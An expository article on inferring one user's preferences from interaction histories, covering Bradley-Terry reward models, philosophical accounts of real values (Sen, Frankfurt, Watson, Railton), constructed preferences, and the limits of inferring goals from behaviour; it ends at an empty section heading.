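# Inferring one user's preferences from past interactions, and telling stable values from taste, context and noise

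## What is inferred from a user's history, and four ways to explain a choice

Preference inference means trying to work out, from what a person has written, chosen or rated, how they judge answers. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which is built on a large language model (a program that generates text), can use the result to favour answers they will judge to be good. For example, one user wants the conclusion first, another wants sources, and a third strongly dislikes flattery. Each of these is an evaluative preference, a standard by which a user judges one answer better than another.

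Consumer products already infer preferences from a user's history. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, depended on strong cues such as a direct request to remember something, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI has since added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on many conversations without being asked. In June 2026 it began rolling out a version that writes a summary the user can read and correct.

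A record of someone's behaviour mixes the effects of their values, their tastes, their circumstances at the time, and inattention. A handful of choices may fit all four explanations about equally well.

### Why model one person at all

Developers usually train an assistant on the pooled choices of many people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of the people who compare answers like directness and 40% like careful caveats. Training on the average then produces a direct assistant for everybody. Someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and tone gets an assistant that is wrong for them on all three.

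The measured gains from acting on this argument are small so far. PRISM is a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them two years later to compare four models blind. Judging by first replies, participants preferred a model tuned partly to their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials and a model tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to predict held-out choices in the original PRISM data. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points of accuracy to a pooled baseline of 65.8%, while a better pooled model with no personal information added 1.11 points.

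Inferring individual preferences is still worthwhile because people really do differ, even where methods fail to exploit the differences. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each participant rewarded longer replies. The average weight on length was 0.23 on their scale, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, roughly one person in eleven would favour the shorter reply, other things equal. A pooled model gets that person's preference on length wrong. Participants had a median of six conversations each, far too few to estimate any individual's weight precisely, but an assistant with memory can accumulate many more.

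### The basic terms and the Bradley-Terry formula

A user history is the stored record of one person's past prompts, texts, choices, ratings, edits or clicks. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a list of tasks, each with the text that the user wrote for it. The most common form of data is the preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the user preferred.

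A reward model gives an answer a score, written r, meant to predict how much people, or one person, will prefer it. To get from scores to choices, most work uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose reply a scores 2.0 and reply b scores 0.6. The gap is 1.4 and e^(−1.4) is about 0.25, so the probability that the user picks a is 1/(1 + 0.25), or about 0.80. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.6 would give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a user picks one kind of reply eight times in ten, training moves the gap towards ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

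A shared model is a reward model that developers fit to many users' choices, with no part specific to any one user. In the 60/40 case it learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and predicts a 60% chance of the direct reply for every user, including those who would always pick the reply with caveats. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate model for each user, when there are only a few comparisons per person, fits the chance features of those comparisons. Most practical methods therefore combine a shared part with a small per-user term.

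Preferences can also be expressed in words. A rubric is an explicit criterion that an answer either meets or fails, such as "states the main objection in the first paragraph". Qiu and colleagues score an answer by the share of a user's rubrics that it meets, so meeting three out of four gives 0.75. A preference profile is any stored account of a user's preferences, in numbers or in words. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, infer one kind, a short description of the values behind a person's ratings. They argue that modelling individuals is attractive because the target is then a single correct answer rather than a spread of opinions, but they note in a footnote that this holds only to the degree that people are consistent with themselves.

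### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula explains a choice with one number, the gap in scores, so anything else that influenced the user is absorbed into that number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these other influences hidden context, meaning whatever affects a choice but is not an input to the model. Its examples include who is choosing, the day of the week, the instructions the person was following, and random error. If z is the hidden context and u(a, z) is the person's real score for option a, the model receives only the overall rate at which a beats b, averaged over all values of z.

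They also prove that a model fitted to such data learns to rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins when compared with each of the others. This ignores how much is at stake when an answer loses. In their example, most students using an admissions assistant come from high-income families and would slightly prefer to read about something other than a grant for poor students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

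The same arithmetic applies to a single user. Someone might read on a phone 80% of the time and want short replies there, but read at a desk the other 20% and want long ones. Their history then shows an 80% preference for short replies, and the model ranks short replies first everywhere, no matter how poorly they serve the user at the desk.

Adding a noise term only partly separates noise from preference. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a parameter β to control how noisy the feedback is. In the usual form, β multiplies the gap in reward between the two options, giving P = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), so a small β brings every choice closer to random. The paper treats β as known and equal for all users. But we can infer only the product of β and the gap from choices, so a model with the same β for everyone can't distinguish a careless user with strong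 preferences from a careful user with weak ones.

### Ten choices and four explanations

Suppose a user compares ten pairs of replies from an assistant and picks the shorter reply in eight and the blunter reply in seven. In six pairs, the chosen reply is both shorter and blunter.

The choices look like decent evidence of some preference, but they barely distinguish "likes short text" from "likes frankness". The counts imply that, of the other four picks, two were shorter and gentler than the rival reply, one was longer and blunter, and one was longer and gentler. So in seven of the ten pairs, one reply was both shorter and blunter, and the user chose it six times. Those seven pairs can't show whether length or bluntness mattered to the user. Only the other three pairs separate the two, and in those the user chose the shorter reply twice and the blunter one once.

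At least four explanations fit the record:

- The user values frankness. A value is a standard that a person endorses on reflection, can give reasons for and applies across different kinds of case (what makes such a standard the person's own is a philosophical dispute in its own right).
- The user has a taste for short text. An idiosyncratic taste may last for years, but it commits the person to nothing beyond its own kind of case.
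- The user was reading on a phone at work. This is a context-dependent choice, one that the situation explains better than any lasting standard does.
- The user chose partly at random. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same thing at different times, with no relevant change in between.

Random choices can look like a preference. Someone who chose between replies by tossing a coin would have only a 5.5% chance of picking the shorter one at least eight times in ten. But a system that looks for patterns will check more than length. If it checks twelve unrelated features, the number Chen and colleagues measured, the chance that coin-tossing produces a split of eight to two or wider, in either direction, on at least one of them is about three in four.

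The explanations can also overlap. A person may value frankness and also be on a phone. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that the weight on length varied both between people and between conversations with the same person. For most of the features they studied, the variation within a person was at least as large as the variation between people.

Researchers disagree about whether preferences for tone and length are lasting or passing. *EpiPersona* (2026) instructs its model to treat style and tone as dynamic and tied to the situation, and to keep the stable category for personality, values and social identity. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) puts tone among the behavioural preferences that are often stable across tasks. Both can be right about different people, so the type of preference alone doesn't settle whether it will last, and it has to be tested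 for each user.

### Four tests that separate the explanations

| Explanation | Same pair shown again | New pairs of the same kind | Situation changes | User asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values frankness | Same choice | Blunter reply, even when it is longer | Still the blunter reply, unless something weightier intervenes | Endorses frankness and gives a reason |
| Taste for short text | Same choice | Shorter reply, even when it is gentler | Still the shorter reply | Reports the liking, with no reason beyond it |
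| Phone at work | Same choice while on the phone | Shorter reply while on the phone | The preference fades at a desk | Mentions the phone, if they remember it |
| Partly random | Often a different choice | The tally drifts back towards five in ten | No clear pattern | No firm answer, or a reason made up afterwards |

Repeating the same pairs tests for noise and very little else. Suppose a user picks the shorter reply in eight of ten pairs. If they have a settled opinion on every pair, they will make the same ten choices the second time. If they decide afresh each time, with a 0.8 probability of picking the shorter reply, the two rounds will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pairs on average. If they toss a coin each time and reached eight by luck, the rounds will agree on about half. When agreement is that low, there is little point in asking whether the choices expressed a value or a taste.

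New pairs of replies can show whether a user prefers frankness or brevity if they are designed to separate the two. They can set a short, tactful reply against a long, blunt one, or hold length fixed and vary only the bluntness. Ten more pairs in which the short reply is also the blunt one would add almost nothing. A value should also carry over to other kinds of cases, so a person who values frankness about their code should want it about their business plan too.

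Changing the situation tests whether the phone explains the choice. Gârbacea argues that time pressure and the stakes of a decision alter what the same user wants, but doesn't measure this. Chen and colleagues measured some effects of the request itself. On average, a reply one standard deviation longer earned 5.56 more points out of 100. That reward rose by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics, and by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of extra length in the user's own prompt. These shifts are a quarter to a third of the average effect, big enough to mislead anyone who samples a user in only one setting. A choice that changes with the situation can still be consistent with a stable value. Someone who values frankness may choose a gentle reply when the message is for a grieving friend, because they hold a second value that matters more in that case.

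Asking users about their preferences takes little effort, and it works better for concrete questions than for broad ones. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The same participants had rated how important seven broad qualities were to them, such as factuality and creativity, but their relative priorities among these showed no detectable relation to the weight they gave length. Psychologists have also shown that people often explain a choice by a plausible theory of what should have mattered, and can even explain choices they never made. A user might credit a reply's honesty when they chose it mainly because it was short enough to fit on the screen.

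### What goes wrong when one explanation passes for another

If the system records a user's taste for short text as a love of frankness, the assistant becomes harsh when the user only wanted it to be quick. Because a value is supposed to apply widely, the error spreads to other tasks, and a user who asks for help with a condolence note gets a blunt one.

The reverse error, recording a user who values frankness as one who wants brevity, can also do harm. Such a user wants to hear objections, risks and bad news, and a standing instruction to be brief can remove them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models drop when told that a user prefers short answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items kept fell from 88% to 70%. GLM-5.3 Flash shortened its answers less, and its share fell from 94% to 87%. The models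 cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, and most of the loss came from the answers being shorter, which a user who values frankness may never have wanted.

If a user prefers short replies when on a phone and the assistant records this as a lasting preference, its replies will be too short in every later desk session. The preference was genuine, but the profile lost the condition attached to it. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests for this by labeling each stored preference "apply" or "suppress", depending on the recipient, task and query. To make that decision, the assistant needs a profile entry that reads "short replies when on a phone" rather than just "short replies".

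If an assistant records noise as a preference, it will keep applying a rule that nobody asked for. The mistake can also be hard to detect, since an assistant that now writes only short replies will collect no further evidence about long ones. If the assistant dismisses a real preference as noise, it falls back on the shared model, which would serve the user with the ten pairs badly. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, every additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so a model built on what people in general reward will tend to favour the longer reply, which this user turned down eight times.

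## Deciding what counts as a user's real values

Suppose a man asks an assistant for feedback on his short stories. When offered two reviews, he nearly always picks the gentler one, but he has written in his settings that he wants blunt criticism even when it stings. One developer might go by his choices and make the assistant gentle, while another follows his instruction and makes it blunt. The developers agree about what he chooses but disagree about which preference is really his, so collecting more of his choices won't settle the question.

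Economists, philosophers and psychologists have the same disagreement, and their answers send a modeller looking for different things.

### Going by choices alone

Economists once explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory that started from the purchases instead and needed no account of the buyer's mind. Someone who buys basket x when they could have afforded basket y has revealed a preference for x. Samuelson added a consistency condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that the same buyer never pick y on another occasion when x is affordable. Anyone whose choices meet a somewhat stronger condition behaves as if they were maximising a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning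 adopted this practice of inferring preferences from choices and representing them as a single number.

The approach is attractive because nobody gets to tell users they are wrong about what they want, but it reveals less than it seems to. The user who picked the shorter reply in eight of ten pairs could not have made contradictory choices if each reply appeared in only one pair, so any ten picks would have satisfied the axiom. Choices can contradict each other only when somebody describes the replies by a feature such as length, so that the two longer picks conflict with the other eight. The modeller supplied that feature, and the choices didn't reveal that the user was choosing by length.

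In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) objected that economists were using a single preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually choose. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between the three motives of narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy means that another person's welfare affects your own, while commitment means doing what you think is right even though you expect to be worse off for it.

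In an example from Sen, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. If choice and preference were the same thing, the first boy would have no answer. But he would have chosen the small apple out of good manners, while wanting the large one.

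Sen's remedy was to let people rank their preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him calling for "rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments". The story writer might choose the reviews that are most comfortable to read, and still think it better to be someone who ranks reviews by how much they improve the story.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that the ranking was always meant to be a person's overall ranking, which includes their manners and principles. Such a ranking can still predict choices, and it may be enough to predict which review the man will pick tomorrow. But a higher place in it no longer implies that the person is better off, or that they approve of having chosen as they did, so an assistant that follows the ranking needs some other reason to think it is helping.

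### Going by what a person endorses

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers such a reason. People want things, and they also have wants about those wants. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire be one's will, meaning the desire that produces action. Frankfurt's best-known case is an addict who craves a drug and wants not to act on the craving. He takes the drug, but he disowns the desire that moves him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has the same craving and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

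Users tell assistants their second-order volitions more often than one might expect, for example by writing "Be blunt with me even when I don't like it" on a settings page. On Frankfurt's view, the story writer has a desire for gentle reviews but identifies with his desire for criticism.

Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that the hierarchy can't explain which desires represent the person. A second-order volition is just another desire, and if it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one needs backing too, and so on without end. Watson instead distinguished two systems. A person's valuational system is whatever leads them, together with their beliefs about the facts, to judge that one action is the best thing to do, all things considered. Their motivational system is whatever moves them to act. People can be motivated to do something they don't value, as with Watson's example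 of a squash player who, while losing badly, has an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in doing this, not even value that other considerations outweigh.

Frankfurt answered the regress by saying that a person can commit to a desire decisively, and that this commitment settles every higher question at once. It is hard to explain what makes a commitment decisive without appealing to something like Watson's judgment of what is best. But Watson's theory has its own problem, which he conceded in 1987. People sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, because those things are fun, and it would be odd to call such choices alien to them. A user who happily reads celebrity gossip every evening, but would rank it below the news if asked, isn't in the addict's position.

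People can easily claim to endorse a value they don't hold, and even believe the claim themselves. Chen and colleagues could find no link between PRISM participants' stated priorities and their choices on length. That result is compatible with Watson's view, since people do fail to act on their values, but it would also appear if participants had ticked qualities because they sounded good. Telling these explanations apart requires further evidence, such as a user who gives a reason for the standard or gives something up to keep to it.

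### Going by what a person would want if they knew more

A user can endorse something out of ignorance. He may sincerely approve of two-line answers about medication because he has never found out what they leave out. A third family of views therefore defines his real values by what he would want with better information.

Richard Brandt's version, from 1979, tests a desire by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind at the right moments, and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his 1986 example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self, in that condition, to want clear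 fluids. David Lewis combined this approach with Frankfurt's in 1989. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it, and a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that nobody could be the informed judge these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, you would have to know what each is like to live, and some lives can only be experienced by someone who doesn't know the alternatives. Someone who has lived in a big city can no longer learn what it is like to grow up in a sheltered village and know nothing else. Even if one mind could hold all that experience, it is unclear why its preferences should have authority over the much more limited person it began as.

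Railton's design resolves part of this objection, because the informed Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie and doesn't impose tastes that only an informed person could enjoy. The rest of the objection has less force for the choices an assistant deals with, since nobody needs to know every possible life to choose between a short answer and a long one. It may be enough to show the user what the short answer left out and ask again.

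Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat informed preferences as a partial solution, in which a system infers what people would want if they thought harder. But if the assistant's guess about this overrides what the user says, the user gets the assistant's opinion presented as his own better judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that some changes in what people want don't come from learning anything. After such a change, neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed.

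### Preferences that people make up as they choose

All these views assume that the person has a preference for the modeller to find. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment that made many psychologists doubt this. They offered people pairs of gambles with nearly equal expected value. In a typical pair, one gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, which is worth $3.95 on average. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. Many people chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the risky one when asked separately to price each. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the risky gamble higher every time they had chosen the safe one.

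According to the explanation that Slovic and others developed, choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws it to the dollar amounts, and people build a preference from whatever the question makes prominent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply this idea to AI systems and conclude that asking for a preference influences how it forms. If so, a user could seem to prefer brevity when comparing replies side by side, where the difference in length is the first thing they notice, but seem indifferent to it when rating replies one at a time. There might be no further fact that determines which result is right.

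In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals with gambles came from poor experimental design, but found that they persisted under tighter controls. In 1996, Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but learn what they are through practice with real consequences. On this view, early choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and short-sighted, and later ones become more stable. Grether and James Cox reported supporting evidence the same year. When people priced gambles in a repeated auction, with feedback from the market, their bids came largely into line with their choices.

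However, stable choices don't prove that a person has discovered what they value. In later experiments, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had just seen in the market. Such bids would become more orderly with practice even if the bidders had nothing to discover. Similarly, a user who has worked with an assistant for a year may know better what suits him, or may have got used to what it provides. His choices would converge in either case. Having him use another style for a while and then choose again would show the difference.

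### Is there a true preference underneath?

Behavioural economists often accept that choices are full of errors, so they estimate what a person would have chosen without the errors and treat the result as the true preference. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this practice, which they called preference purification. They wrote that it models a human being as a faultless rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its instructions, but psychology gives no evidence of such an agent.

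Infante and colleagues argue from the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the display. The purifier calls this an error caused by limited attention or weak will. Infante and colleagues ask what the customer would choose if he had perfect attention, memory and self-control. Those abilities don't determine an answer. He could reason flawlessly and still feel more like cake when he sees cake first, because reasoning well doesn't require having desires that are unaffected by the display.

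The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting mistakes doesn't require belief in an inner agent. If someone drinks petrol because he believes it is water, we can say that he would have preferred not to, whatever we think about the rest of his mind. That seems right for errors of fact. If a user chose a short reply because he misread the dose in the long one, a modeller can learn little from that choice about the length he prefers. But Hausman's defence covers only mistakes that somebody can identify. It doesn't show that a user will still have a preference about length once a modeller has subtracted the effects of display order, device and mood. For some users the most accurate entry may be "short when he sees the short one first", which is hardly a standard.

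### How far stability helps

Many methods treat a preference as real if it persists, partly because a user's history is dated and so can show persistence. But persistence doesn't work as a definition of a value, because it includes lasting preferences that aren't values and excludes values that don't last.

A woman might ask an assistant every night for six years whether a mole looks cancerous, and always pick the reply that reassures her. Her retest agreement (how often a person makes the same choice when asked the same question again later) would be close to perfect. But if she regards the habit as an illness and is in treatment for it, her preference is like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes he didn't.

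Suppose a man reads about slaughterhouses on Sunday and gives up meat. On Monday his history contains three hundred requests for meat recipes and one message saying he has stopped. If he means it and can say why, he already holds the value. An assistant that waits for three hundred vegetarian requests before believing him will keep suggesting meat for a long time. He may lapse by spring, and an assistant might reasonably watch for that. A lapse would show that he found the value hard to keep, or perhaps that he held it less deeply than he thought, but not that Monday's message was insincere.

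Consistent preferences can also have an arbitrary starting point. In experiments by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, people first considered whether they would pay a price taken from the last digits of their social security number. Those digits then influenced how much they would pay for wine and chocolates. Their prices were sensible relative to one another, with better wine priced above ordinary wine, but the overall level depended on an arbitrary number. A system that checked only whether a person's answers were consistent would have missed that influence.

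Stability is still useful as evidence. Someone who makes the same pick in March and in September, in different moods and on different devices, probably wasn't choosing at random. If they also learned something relevant in between and didn't change their mind, the preference has passed a weak version of Brandt's test. Stability counts for much less if nothing ever challenged the preference, for example because the assistant stopped offering alternatives. A stable preference also predicts the next choice well, whatever its moral standing.

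A user's choices may be inconsistent because of noise, a change of preference, or a conflict between values. Noise is scattered throughout the history. A change of preference begins at a particular time and tends to spread to related choices, so a man who gave up meat may also ask about leather shoes. When two values conflict, choices vary with what is at stake. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from passing wants to abstract, comparatively persistent values, so a preference that lasts is somewhat more likely to be a value. But people reverse even some of their moral choices when asked again, so anyone who required perfect consistency would find very few values.

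### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

No history of interactions, however large, is enough by itself to settle what a user really values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not determine what the person wants.

Their argument involves three objects. A policy, π, gives the person's action in each situation. A reward function, R, gives a number for how much the person wants each action there. A planner, p, represents everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias and lapses of attention. It maps a reward function to a policy, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and wants to know R, but doesn't know p either, which is like having to name one of two numbers when told only that their product is 12.

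Take any reward function at all, and pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The pair fits the behaviour perfectly. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function whatever. Simplify the running example to a user who always picks the shorter reply, and at least these accounts fit equally well:

- He wants short replies and chooses competently.
- He wants long replies and reliably does the opposite of what he wants.
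- He wants nothing in particular, and his thumb goes to the shorter text by reflex.
- He wants exactly to have made the choices he made, each for its own sake, and succeeds every time.
- He wants frank and complete replies, but on a phone his patience runs out after a hundred words.

Some of these explanations are silly, but a preference for simple ones, Occam's razor, does not remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner p and reward function R. Applying p to R generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The silly pairs come very close to this minimum. "He wants exactly what he does" needs only the program for the policy and a line that gives a reward of 1 for whatever it outputs and 0 for anything else. The reflex account needs only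 the same program and a reward function that is zero everywhere.

The account with the phone and the impatience must also specify how fast patience runs out, how much frankness is worth against length, and which failures count as failures. None of that can be read from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account is probably longer than the silly ones. They do prove that the silly pairs are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and that reversing the signs of both planner and reward changes the length very little. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

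The Bradley-Terry formula, with the noise parameter β multiplying the reward gap, has a simpler form of the same flaw. If a user picks the shorter reply eight times in ten, the formula fits those choices with β = 1 and a gap of 1.39 in favour of the short reply. It fits them equally well with β = −1 and a gap of −1.39, which would mean that the user prefers long replies but usually picks the one he likes less. Developers rule out the second solution by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but does not come from the data.

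All the pairs that fit predict the same choices, so a system that only has to guess which of two replies the user will pick can ignore the problem. The problem returns when the assistant is supposed to do better than the user's own choices, for example by writing something he has never seen or deciding whether to mention a risk that a short answer would omit. In such cases, the assistant should behave differently under the reflex account than under the impatience account. An assistant that knows nothing about the planner has no safe option, because whatever it does, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

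Knowing how a person made a decision can help identify their values when behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think she will probably lose because he is so confident. We could tell which if we could read her decision procedure and knew what its parts stood for. For a human user, the nearest substitute is to ask what they were paying attention to.

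Inferring a user's values from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people plausibly want and what counts as a mistake. These can't be learned from observation. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and agree well enough to discuss other people's behaviour. A modeller can choose from several such assumptions.

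The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what they want and err at random. This rules out a user who consistently chooses against his own preferences, but it mistakes systematic errors for preferences. If an app always puts the shorter reply on the left and the user tends to tap the left one, his choices will look like a preference for short replies. Shuffling the positions fixes this, but only because the developer has assumed that users don't value the left position itself.

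Modellers can also write particular biases into the planner, such as impatience, and estimate them together with the preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what happens when the modeller leaves a bias out. They favour resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. If so, a choice made after a minute's reading is better evidence of what someone values than a quick tap. If the user with the ten pairs picked the short reply when he chose quickly and the blunt one when he took his time, the case for frankness gets stronger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assuming resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The assumption is promising but unproven, and a person acting on a compulsion can also deliberate at length.

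A modeller might also believe the user's own explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on these alone, because people's accounts of their values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Still, an explanation such as "I was on the train" gives the modeller information about the planner that no number of similar choices would have provided.

### Preferences as proxies, and when taste is enough

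Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly from these difficulties that preferences shouldn't be an assistant's target. They argue that "preference" is a thin concept, which can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment. A preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason, and without the reason nobody can tell how it should extend to a new case. They hold that people construct preferences out of values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values and can serve as a proxy for them.

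They propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards for the situation, and then decides. For the user with the ten pairs, the standards might be frankness, ease of reading and tact. On a phone, ease of reading gets more weight, so the choice changes even though the standards don't. A single score for each reply can't express this. A person may also be unable to weigh the standards against each other. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone facing it may have no preference without being indifferent, but a form that requires a click will still record a preference.

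They add that comparison data may not show what raters want, because raters who say which reply follows the instructions better are judging how good it is of its kind. In their view, an assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, which includes understanding the user's values, leaving hard choices to the user and respecting other people. Society would have to work out that ideal collectively.

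One objection is that looking for deeper values is excessive for low-stakes help, where users only want their tastes satisfied. A user who asks for metric units and no emojis has no deeper value for the assistant to uncover, and would find it tiresome to be asked for reasons. The approach could also be disrespectful, because an assistant that serves an ideal other people negotiated could overrule a user's harmless tastes for the user's own good.

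Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single reward score can work in narrow settings where people readily trade one consideration against another, such as groceries, travel plans and the balance between correctness and length in maths homework. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how widely a recorded preference should apply. A taste for short text does no harm when applied to recipe instructions, but the losses that *Remembered as Brief* measured came from applying it to answers that contained decision-critical items. So the opposing view looks right about taste, as long as the system applies the preference only to the kind of case it came from and the user can easily see and undo its effects. A preference that will affect advice about health, money or other people needs stronger evidence than a series of clicks.

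### What each account tells a modeller to measure

| Account | What to measure | What it implies for the story writer |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Which review he picks, over many pairs that vary in order and length | Gentle reviews |
| Higher-order endorsement | Which desire he wants to win: standing instructions, limits he sets himself, regret about his own choices | Blunt reviews |
| Valuational system | Which kind he judges better, and his reasons | Blunt, if he can say what harsh criticism does for his stories |
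| Informed preference | What he picks after seeing the faults that a gentle review left out | Open until someone shows him |
| Constructed preference | Whether the result survives a change from pairs to ratings, or to editing a review himself | There may be no single answer |
| Discovered preference | What he picks after revising several stories with each kind of review | Later choices count for more than early ones |
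| Critique of purification | What he picks in each setting, with no averaging across settings | Perhaps gentle at night and blunt before a deadline |
| Preferences as proxies | The standards behind a choice, and how he weighs them in the situation | He may value both encouragement and improvement |

A log of clicks is enough for the revealed-preference row and, if it records the setting, for the critique of purification. The other rows need more, such as an instruction, a reason, or a fresh choice after new information or experience. When two measurements disagree, the modeller can store both. The story writer's entry would then record that he picks gentle reviews but has asked for blunt ones, and an assistant could ask him which he wants for this story.

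## Choosing and reading the evidence in a history

Most of a user history is less deliberate than the story writer's written wish. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, expect quick, automatic acts to outnumber deliberate ones in most logs, because people can do more of whatever takes less time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that platforms get orders of magnitude more data from watching their users than from surveys. Most of the evidence developers have is therefore the kind that is hardest to interpret.

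| Evidence | What it can show | What else could have produced it | How much a history holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the user wrote | Their habits as a writer | The recipient, the genre, a template, haste | A lot, though most prompts are short |
| Edits to a draft | What they wouldn't let stand, and what they put in its place | An error of fact, a recipient's taste, an employer's style rules | Some, if they work on drafts at all |
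| Choices between two replies | Which one they preferred on that occasion | Position on the screen, a mistake in one reply, chance | Little, since the assistant has to offer two replies |
| Ratings | How good they found one reply | A habit of scoring high or low, mood, whether the task worked out | Little |
| Clicks and skips | What got their attention | Position, habit, temptation, a slip of the thumb | By far the most |
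| Explicit statements | What they believe they want | The wording of a question, a passing annoyance, a wish to sound good | Little |

The last column is a rough ordering, and the mix will differ between a chat assistant, a shopping site and an email program.

### Writing as the user and writing for the user

A person's own writing is good evidence of how an assistant should draft an email in their name, but weaker evidence of what kind of answers they want to read. Someone who types "fix this" in lower case hasn't asked for replies in lower case. A lawyer may write dense paragraphs because the court expects them, but want bullet points from an assistant.

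One version of the mistake is to assume that people who write briefly want brief replies. Chen and colleagues' figures from PRISM support this only weakly. When a user's prompt was a standard deviation shorter, the reward for a longer reply fell by only about a quarter, so that user would still be expected to favour the longer reply. An assistant that matched reply length to prompt length would, on average, give terse users replies they liked less.

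People also often adapt their behaviour to their best guess about how a system works (*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, 2021). A user who thinks the assistant understands only keywords will write in keywords, and one who believes that every click trains the system may click on things to train it.

An edit comes closer to a judgment of the assistant's own work, since it pairs a text the user wouldn't accept with one they would. But a user who cuts the apology from a draft email may dislike apologies, or may know that this client does. Sentences the user left alone are harder to interpret, because the user may have approved of them or may have stopped reading. Restructuring an argument also takes much longer than deleting a sentence, so a record of edits will probably make users look more concerned with wording, and less with structure, than they are.

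### What users can say about their own preferences

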